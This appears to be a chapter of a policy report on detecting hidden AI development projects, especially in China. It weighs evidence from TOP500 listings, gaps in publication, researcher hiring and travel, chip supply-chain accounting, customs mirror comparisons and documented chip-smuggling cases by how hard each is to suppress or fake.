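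China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) announced that a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen had performed 2.198 quintillion calculations per second while drawing about 42 MW. Preprints had described its architecture months earlier. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so American sanctions on its operator could do less harm. According to hearsay reported by Lockwood, its designers had to argue with officials for permission to submit the result. LineShine still led the November list, and TOP500 (2026) notes that China reported no other big system.

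The TOP500 list remains a poor guide to AI capability because its main benchmark measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. LineShine came fourth on the TOP500's test of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives it a peak of 40.2 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, which would make it equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, less than 2% of Colossus 2. Lockwood doubts that the processor supports 8-bit arithmetic, and a 16-bit comparison gives only about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

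Most large cloud companies never submitted their AI clusters to the TOP500 list of supercomputers. In a 2025 study cited by Reuters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues judged that xAI's Colossus was probably more powerful than the US government's El Capitan, which then led the list. Microsoft's Eagle is in the top ten, but company clusters are missing so often that a monitor can infer almost nothing from an absence.

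### What laboratories leave out

Commercial AI laboratories have also become less open about how they build their models. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 but, citing competition and safety, withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and method of building the dataset. Stanford HAI found that the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models of 2025 left out similar details. Withholding this information does developers little harm, because customers can still judge a model by using it, and it prevents rivals from learning from their work.

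Some government actions increase disclosure, while others may reduce it. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used, for the EU's AI Office, but the public doesn't see it. The Chinese government has announced draft export controls that CNAS interprets as a possible retreat from China's embrace of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

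### When silence gives a project away

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading foreign specialists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the work had evidently become secret and that the Soviet Union should begin its own.

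In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that fission papers had disappeared from American journals because the work had become secret. He was right. American physicists had set up a committee in 1940 to review papers on uranium, and journals held back the sensitive ones until after the war. An earlier attempt failed in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris went ahead anyway, and others saw little point in keeping quiet. The letter's influence on Stalin is uncertain, because Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941.

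The inference worked because about a hundred papers had appeared within a year of fission's discovery, giving Flyorov a baseline. He knew the authors by name and could see that they had stopped publishing abruptly and at about the same time. War work on radar could innocently explain why some of them had stopped, but it was a weak explanation for a whole field stopping at such an exciting time.

The likelihood ratio shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a state with a secret project silences the relevant field half the time, while a field with no secret project falls silent 2% of the time. Silence then has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, which raises a 20% estimate that a secret project exists to 86%. Now suppose that 95% of laboratories with an undisclosed large model say nothing about their compute, as do 90% of those without one. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90,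 or about 1.06, which raises a 20% estimate that a laboratory has such a model to 21%.

Most AI researchers who stop publishing today do so for reasons unrelated to a secret program. An engineer who publishes every year, for example, will often stop after joining a company. A halt in publishing is more likely to indicate secret work at universities and state institutes, where people still need papers for their degrees and promotions. If a dozen named specialists in, say, training across distant data centers all stopped publishing within one season, that would deserve attention.

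The monitor must also check whether papers have stopped appearing or have only become inaccessible. When CNKI closed its dissertations to foreigners, East View noted that searching, abstracts and citation data still worked. A monitor could not read the theses but could still count them by subject and author, which is enough for Flyorov's method. The suspension therefore did not make it look as if publication had stopped.

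Gaps within a document can be informative too. Dongarra's report gives LineShine's core count, memory bandwidth and network design in detail, but notes that nobody has stated the processor's exact model, manufacturer or fabrication process. Lockwood noticed that one paper specified another Chinese supercomputer's memory precisely but described LineShine's only as "DDR memory". LineShine also has a faster memory, and from its capacity and speed he concluded that it was probably an older type that a Chinese company may have begun shipping in 2025. These omissions stand out because the surrounding details are precise, and they all concern parts of the machine that sanctions could affect.

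### Paper mills and inflated counts

Anyone who wants to look stronger can buy publications. Paper mills sell fabricated or low-quality articles, or a place on the author list. Their customers are usually individuals who need a promotion, but the papers still count toward national totals. In 2023 Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from the journals of its subsidiary Hindawi, largely because of manipulated peer review. Groups of authors can also inflate citation counts by citing one another, and brokers sell citations.

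The same trick works with patents, because an examiner judges whether an invention is new and does not test how well it performs. For years Chinese local governments paid people to file, which encouraged worthless applications, and in 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to the subsidies. Patent totals from that period therefore reflect both research effort and the subsidies. Paper counts also fail Spence's condition, because a bought paper costs a weak laboratory no more than a strong one.

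If a laboratory publishes its code and finished model, others can run them and are likely to expose a false claim about the method. To pass this check, the laboratory would need a method that works, so it would already have most of what it claimed. Repeating the training is a stronger check, but few outsiders can afford it for the largest models. Testers can also directly check laboratories' benchmark claims about released models.

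Even a genuine paper with working code can misstate the effort behind it. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3, the base model it built R1 on. It reported about $5.6 million of compute for V3, which excludes earlier research and experiments. If another team repeated the method for the same money, that would confirm the stated sum is enough, but DeepSeek could still have spent more. A laboratory that wanted to appear to have fewer chips could easily understate its compute, and detecting this would take evidence about its chips, buildings or electricity as well as its papers.

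Procurement records can also mislead. Costello found that they often disguised American chips by describing the servers that contained them as domestic. A ministry could also post tenders for equipment it never meant to buy, though this would waste its real suppliers' time and might lead them to ignore its notices.

### Rating the indicator

On the scale set out earlier, publications and public records are easy for both firms and states to hide or fake. A firm can leave the amount of compute it used out of a paper. A state can classify one project's contracts and tell the project's staff not to publish, which looks like ordinary military secrecy. Hiding the evidence becomes moderately hard when a project recruits many well-known academics at once, or when a state closes a whole register and people notice.

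| Record | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Low, or moderate if many known authors stop together | Low for counts and stated compute, high for a result others have reproduced |
| Procurement notices | Low for one project, moderate for the whole system | Low |
| Company registers | Low for one firm behind a shell company, moderate for a whole register | Low |

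Some records are more credible than others, even in a category with a low rating. An organisation has little reason to invent evidence that embarrasses it, so a PLA laboratory's request for chips it is not supposed to have is more believable than a press release about a breakthrough. Monitors can rely most on embarrassing records, especially if they saved a copy before the page disappeared, and should give much less weight to a search that finds nothing.

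## Hiring and the movements of researchers

A project that publishes nothing still has to recruit people. Monitors can read employers' job advertisements and follow the movements of individual specialists. An employer can change its advertisements in minutes, but a well-known researcher's move is much harder to hide, because most experienced researchers have former colleagues, students and old web pages that the new employer does not control.

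### What monitors read

A job advertisement usually gives the employer, the place and the skills wanted. A firm that advertises for engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together probably expects to have that many. Profiles on career networks give job titles and starting dates. Conference programs list speakers with their employers, so a monitor can see who came and who stopped coming. The affiliations on a researcher's papers outline their career.

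A technical report can show that researchers have left. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, published in April 2026, lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors and marks ten as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). A Chinese newspaper cited by TechNode counted at least five core developers who had left since the second half of 2025, from areas including base models and reasoning. A rival could use this information to learn which skills DeepSeek had lost.

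### Two attempts to measure an AI workforce

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and could review 211 of them. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, and inferred where each person had studied and worked from the affiliations on past publications. Of the 201 researchers with usable records, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

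The method has several sources of error. Eleven authors had no profile in the catalog. Another ten, who averaged only 4.4 publications, had a profile but no institution, so the method tends to miss junior people. Two versions of the R1 paper also list different authors, with nine names appearing in only one of them.

Confusion between people with the same name is probably a bigger problem. The catalog listed 15 of the 201 authors at American institutions in 2025, including a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. Someone who built DeepSeek's models is unlikely to work at a children's hospital, so the catalog has probably merged some authors with other people who share their names. These errors would inflate the count of authors with American experience.

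The Hoover Institution (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, close to the earlier 55.2%. But the share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10% to 24%, so the method now misses more of DeepSeek's staff.

Job advertisements cover many more employers but give less information about each one. In *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023) used Chinese advertisements from spring 2021 to find where employers wanted AI staff, and looked separately at the defense and surveillance sectors. CSET's *Summary of Assessing China's AI Workforce* reports a sample of 58,228 postings, 78% of them in three regions.

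The main difficulty is deciding which jobs count as AI jobs. CSET's *China's AI Workforce* analyzed 6.8 million job postings and found that only about 10% of the technical jobs used terms, such as "machine learning", that placed them in the field with certainty. Counting whole occupations instead includes people who never work on AI and leaves out AI developers with other job titles, as CSET explains elsewhere. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* describes software trained on 56,000 American postings and checked against experts' labels for some of them. Such methods can show where an industry is growing, but they are poorly suited to finding one deliberately hidden project.

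### Advertisements with no job, and jobs with no advertisement

An employer can easily hide a vacancy, especially a senior one, by not advertising it or by advertising for a "software engineer" and explaining the work at the interview. CSET found that most of the Chinese postings sought people with up to about five years' experience, and suggested that experienced hires may find jobs through social networks instead. The specialists a monitor most wants to follow are therefore the least likely to appear in job advertisements.

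Vacancies are just as easy to invent. A firm that needs 50 engineers and a firm that needs none can both post 500 advertisements for roughly the same fee, so the number of advertisements, like the number of papers, fails Spence's condition. Honest employers can also make the count misleading, for example by leaving an advertisement up after filling the post.

When a firm advertises many jobs, a monitor can check whether new employees appear on career networks in the following year. If few do, the vacancies may have been false, or the firm may have told its recruits to stay off the networks. Hiring data alone cannot show whether the firm is exaggerating its work or hiding it, but the gap gives the monitor reason to look at the firm's chips and buildings.

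### Why known specialists are harder to hide

Specialists in a small field tend to know one another. When one of them changes jobs, stops answering email or misses the annual conference, former students and co-authors notice, and the new employer cannot tell them all to keep quiet. Larger projects are also harder to hide because they hire more people.

Suppose each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaving a public trace in a given year, such as a remark to a journalist, a careless profile or a former colleague's post. The chance of at least one trace that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 18% for 200 people and 63% for 1,000. It is also about 63% for 200 people over five years.

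| Chance of a trace per person per year | 31 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 27% | 87% | over 99% |

DeepSeek's papers suggest how many people might have to keep a project secret. Zegart and Johnston counted 31 people who were authors on all five early papers, while the paper on the V3 model alone had 197 authors. Nearly a quarter of those 197 worked only on data annotation, business or compliance, so people other than researchers would also have to keep quiet.

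The formula assumes that people act independently, but colleagues who share an employer and a security office do not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that security is perfect and nobody leaves a trace, and a 50% chance that it is lax and *p* is 0.2%. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but the chance of a trace from 1,000 people falls from 63% to 43%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many people are involved. Dependence can also make concealment harder, because once one person has talked, journalists know what to ask the others.

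A concealer can also lower *p* or *n* directly. Vetting lowers *p* by removing candidates who seem likely to talk, but it slows recruitment and may exclude some of the best people. Isolating teams lowers *n*, because fewer people know enough to give the project away. A state can go further than a firm by threatening prison and deciding who may leave the country. Legal protection for whistleblowers would raise *p*, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes it as part of a treaty, and whistleblowers are not a public source of information.

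New graduates have few publications or contacts, so hardly anyone outside their university will notice where they go. Researchers who have never worked abroad are also harder for foreigners to follow. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers have never worked abroad, so a Chinese project can draw on many capable people whose absence foreign colleagues would not notice.

### Recruits under false names

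The best-documented recent case of hidden recruitment involves the machines that make advanced chips. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype of its most advanced machine. ASML is the only company that sells such machines, and it has never sold one in China. The prototype had been running since early 2025 but had not yet produced a working chip.

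One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Once inside, he recognized other former ASML employees, who were also using aliases. According to two people with knowledge of the project, recruits were told that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building or even that they were there. Many of the recruits had recently retired, so their disappearance from the field probably looked ordinary.

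The aliases could not hide people's identities from those who already knew them, and the project became public because people spoke to Reuters. Its report relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, and another source independently confirmed the false identity cards. All of the sources were anonymous, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which coordinates the wider effort, answered questions, so the account depends on Reuters' judgment of its sources.

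Some of this recruitment was already visible in public records. Government documents listed signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for semiconductor experts working abroad. In March 2025 an institute in Changchun that worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for researchers with doctorates in the field. Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light sources, now headed a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents in 18 months. A monitor could have concluded that China was gathering specialists to build such a machine, but none of these records showed that a prototype was running. In April ASML's chief executive was still saying that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

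The case also tests the trace calculation. Reuters reported that the wider effort involved thousands of engineers. If only 1,000 of them had worked for three years with a *p* of 0.1%, the chance of a public trace would have been 95%. Either the true *p* was much lower, or few of them knew enough to reveal anything. The second explanation fits Reuters' account, in which Huawei kept teams apart and few employees knew the scope of the work. This secrecy was hard on staff. Those on the semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

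A similar case followed in July 2026, when *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, another Reuters report by Potkin, named a state-owned company, Aishengna, as the maker of a less advanced type of chip machine. The company had been on the public register since August 2023, with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), but had no website and had disclosed nothing about its work. An anonymous source identified it and said that it had absorbed the team of a known startup, Yuliangsheng. Corporate and recruitment records supported this account by showing the two companies at the same address, but the reporter had to be given a name before looking them up.

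### Limits on travel

China has also begun to control where some of its AI specialists can travel. In 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article *The Straits Times* ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The government decides whom to restrict partly by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and could not establish how many people the rule covered.

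The restrictions widened in September. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips, according to a later Bloomberg report that InternetUA summarized in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A political scientist told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly Beijing applies these rules.

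The government says it is worried about technology leaking, and none of these reports suggests that it aims to hide a particular project. But the restrictions make absences harder to interpret. Suppose a specialist on a secret project has a 60% chance of missing the main foreign conferences, and one on ordinary work has a 20% chance. An absence is then three times as likely if the specialist is on a secret project, so it raises a 20% estimate that they are on one to 43%. If travel limits raise the two chances to 90% and 60%, an absence is 1.5 times as likely, and the estimate rises only to 27%.

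Bloomberg noted that the restrictions may make it harder for Chinese AI firms to attract and keep staff, and may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

### Whether AI agents shrink the team

A project is easier to hide if a small team can do the work of a large one. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaving a public trace, cutting a project from 200 people to 100 lowers the yearly chance of at least one trace from 18% to about 10%. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code and running experiments, might make such cuts possible.

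There is little evidence on this point. Laboratories that publish figures on the share of their research that AI agents do are measuring their own products, and outsiders cannot check those figures against staff records. The share of tasks that agents do is also a poor guide to headcount, because a laboratory whose engineers work faster may attempt more instead of employing fewer people.

DeepSeek's author lists suggest that its teams have grown. The V3 paper of December 2024 listed about 150 people in research and engineering roles, and the V4 report 16 months later listed nearly 300. An author list is an imperfect count of staff, since V4's includes people who had left. DeepSeek also had no reason to keep its team small, so the lists cannot show how few people could have done the same work in secret.

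If agents take over the routine work of junior engineers, a project will need fewer people, but each will be more likely, on average, to leave a trace. Those who remain will be experienced specialists, whose disappearance is the easiest to notice. Agents also run on chips, so a project that uses them instead of staff needs more compute.

### Rating the indicator

Job advertisements rate as easy to hide and easy to fake, for both firms and states. For well-known specialists, where they work and what they work on need separate ratings. A firm can rarely stop others in the field from learning that it has hired a dozen prominent people, but it can use confidentiality agreements to hide which project they joined. A state can also hide where they work, but this requires aliases and isolation and makes life harder for the staff.

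Hiring claims are hardest to fake when they name a person. A laboratory that falsely claimed to employ a prominent researcher would need that person to go along with the lie, and former colleagues could contradict it. Paying the researcher for a part-time title is easier, because the affiliation is then real even if the person does little work.

| Evidence | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
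| Job advertisements | Low | Low |
| Careers of little-known staff | Low | Low |
| Where known specialists work | Moderate for a state, high for a firm | High, or moderate through a part-time title |
| What known specialists work on | Low | Low |

By these ratings, watching a few hundred named specialists is better than counting thousands of job advertisements. A monitor can check each year where those people are and save the pages that show it, and anyone hiding AI work has to explain each absence separately.

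## Trade in AI chips and the equipment that makes them

A secret project can give its recruits false names, as the Shenzhen laboratory did, but it still needs chips to train a large model. Nearly all of the best chips come from a few companies, which sell worldwide, publish accounts and mostly answer to governments other than the project's own.

### A narrow supply chain

Production starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which is used by the ASML machines that the Shenzhen laboratory set out to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten list the other steps that depend on one or a few companies. TSMC has a near-monopoly on logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic chip busy. No company matches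 TSMC at CoWoS, the packaging process that joins logic and memory into a finished AI chip.

| Stage | Who does it | What the records could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Which factories could make leading chips, well before the chips exist |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, almost alone | How many wafers each chip designer ordered |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Whether memory sales fit the declared number of AI chips |
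| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Mainly TSMC | How many AI chips left the production line |

The companies keep most of these records private, so outsiders work from earnings reports and analysts' estimates. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's advanced wafers, its CoWoS packaging and the supply of high-bandwidth memory went to the leading chip designers. Most leading AI chips need all three, so each estimate can be checked against the other two. To hide a tenth of its output, a designer would need its suppliers to understate their sales too.

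An inspector with access to the factories could follow every chip from the wafer to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would work today, partly because a factory able to make leading chips is too large and complex to build in secret. However, China has several known factories that no outsider may enter, which is a separate problem.

### Chip accounting

Chip accounting starts from the total number of chips sold. A monitor subtracts the chips it can trace to known owners and asks who might hold the rest.

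Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI totals of 20.2 million chips made and 15.7 million traced, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. They describe these as chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the figures measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as owning around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million.

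Most of the traced compute belongs to five American companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, they had 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 852,000 and xAI (now SpaceXAI) about 550,000, bringing the total to 15.7 million.

To get these numbers, Epoch AI begins with Nvidia's statements about how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. It divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. The analysts' figures implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia chips in 2025. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center sales from about 11% to about 13%.

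| Step | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total sold | 20.2 |
| Traced to named companies | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder sold officially to Chinese buyers | 1.12 |
| Part held by everyone else | 3.36 |
| The same, less Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips (0.66) | 2.7 |

Innocent owners probably hold most of the chips in the last figure. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and Tesla, which has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would trace many of these chips and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster built from the untraced chips.

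A remainder is the difference between two large estimates, so a small error in either can change it a lot. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole unexplained quantity. Other owners hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, which puts Nvidia's total near 13 million. An error of one percentage point in the hyperscalers' share would therefore change the remainder by about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

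Some uncertainties in the total don't affect the untraced remainder. Epoch AI estimates the chips Google designs for itself at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents and counts all of them as Google's, so an error in that estimate changes the total and the traced part by the same amount.

Estimates of the untraced remainder also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. If the untraced share stayed at 22%, the remainder would be about 11 million, more than twice the 2025 figure.

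Chip accounting can therefore show that a large hidden stock is possible, but not who has it or where it is.

### Mirror comparison

Customs records can help show where AI chips and the equipment that makes them are sent. A legal shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's, so a monitor can compare the two.

Two countries' records of the same trade seldom match exactly, even when both report honestly. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Two customs offices may put the same machine under different codes. Goods that pass through a third country are the most awkward to compare, because importers often record where a product was made while exporters record where they sent it. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server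 to a Singapore dealer who sells it on to China, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026 and described it as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Freight and insurance cannot explain a sixfold difference, and shipping delays can explain little of it over two years. Sales through third countries could explain more. A monitor could test for that by also counting Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong and checking whether the gap closes.

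The method works here because smugglers need to deceive officials only in the country that restricts the export. China doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, so the importer can describe them truthfully on arrival. Beijing could defeat the method by altering or withholding its import statistics, but that would also affect its data on ordinary trade, and analysts would notice.

### Smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

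The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling is the best-documented attempt to hide this trade.

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the charges, which are allegations, concern $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips, and that the indictment does not name Super Micro. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that prosecutors specifically claim only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, although they also say that most of the servers ordered by a front company went there, arguing that it had no room to keep or use so many. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long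 before the case became public.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, came under suspicion because of a mismatch in chip counts. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has shown publicly where those chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026) has since traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners that may have ties to China.

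Smaller cases are more common. In February 2025 Singapore's police arrested three men over servers with Nvidia chips that later went to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers declared as computer components and bound for another Asian country.

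Using open trade records alone, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, about half of one percent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

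Such records are still useful for finding leads. In an earlier study of illicit nuclear trade by C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also called *Signals in the Noise*, machine learning software picked 50 new leads from more than four million public records. The US government later added at least ten of the entities the project identified to an export control list.

Sellers inside China also exposed the trade, since they need customers and break no Chinese law by advertising. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Large orders also attract the manufacturer's attention. One broker's $120 million sale was so large that Nvidia's staff had to visit to check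 that the buyer had installed the equipment.

### How many chips got through

Official evidence consists of individual cases, and estimates of the total come from research groups. Epoch AI added up the public allegations through the end of 2025 and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that tally, Super Micro with roughly 141,000 and Megaspeed with 111,000. Without them, the public evidence would have covered only about 30,000.

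To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what fraction comes to light. Its median guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends more on this guess than on the known cases. If 150,000 of the chips in known cases really arrived, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, about 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

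A second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives around 120,000 chips, close to CNAS's estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the first method and 700,000 by the second. Its blended estimate is 660,000 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk began from CNAS's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model.

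The Malaysian customs gap is a rough check from different data. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, if every server held chips of that kind. This is well within the estimate, as expected when Malaysia is only one of several routes, but some of the same servers may appear in both counts.

These estimates describe a commercial black market, which is easier to detect than a state program would be. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and considers purchases that users arrange themselves much harder for journalists to discover. A government buying for one secret project would have good reason to avoid dealers who advertise.

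### What trade records miss

The standard international customs codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a website that charts trade statistics. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the more detailed American codes by whether the goods help to build or run AI infrastructure. By that measure, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. This measure shows how the whole industry is growing, but not how many AI chips crossed a border.

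The choice of customs code can also change the reported total. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month, citing the same Taiwanese agency. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from the choice of codes or from a revision.

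Both reports raised the possibility that Malaysia was passing the machines on to China. But Malaysia was also building data centers, which would produce the same surge in imports, so the surge alone was weak evidence. Washington wanted better evidence and asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, the country's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). Tracking chips through each additional country requires another government's cooperation.

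Chips rented abroad don't appear in the trade statistics of the renter's country. In March 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so most of them have no need to hide the rentals.

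China could be renting a large amount of US compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online analysis, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available for rent. Chip accounting can't show how many of these China uses, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company. A newer Epoch AI database estimates who uses the chips, but only for five American developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" rule requiring cloud companies to identify their clients.

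Another gap is the stock of chips that a country bought before monitoring began. Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls, and later imported almost $18 billion of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia has officially sold China the equivalent of 400,000 H100s since 2022. Nvidia's accounts show roughly how many of these chips exist, but not where they are. Even a treaty that tracked every new chip would depend on each state to declare honestly the chips it already had.

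### Chips that never cross a border

China's domestic chip production is the gap in trade records most likely to grow. Chips made and used in China don't appear in any other country's customs records, and the Chinese government decides what to publish about the factories that make them.

China's output of AI chips is still small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a recent model, against 6.89 million for the United States, or 0.9 to 2.3%. This share is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American designers, including Google, rather than with Nvidia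 alone.

A small share of world production can still supply a large project. If official Nvidia sales account for 400,000 of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China, then about 700,000 came from Huawei and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents. A monitor who watched only chip imports would have missed this data center.

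Imports further up the supply chain are a partial substitute. Chinese factories still depend on imported memory and lithography machines. This evidence will weaken as China replaces those imports with its own products, and Reuters' report on Aishengna suggests that it has begun to do so for one type of machine. Exports could also provide evidence. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports that Malaysia may buy Huawei chips for its national AI program, which would put some of Huawei's output into Malaysia's import records.

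### False buyers and empty orders

Anyone who wants to appear to have fewer chips can have someone else buy them on paper. This takes more accomplices than inventing a job advertisement. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe employees of the seller, a front company and a network of brokers, who all had to keep up the story. The supposed owner must also be able to show the chips, which Megaspeed had trouble doing.

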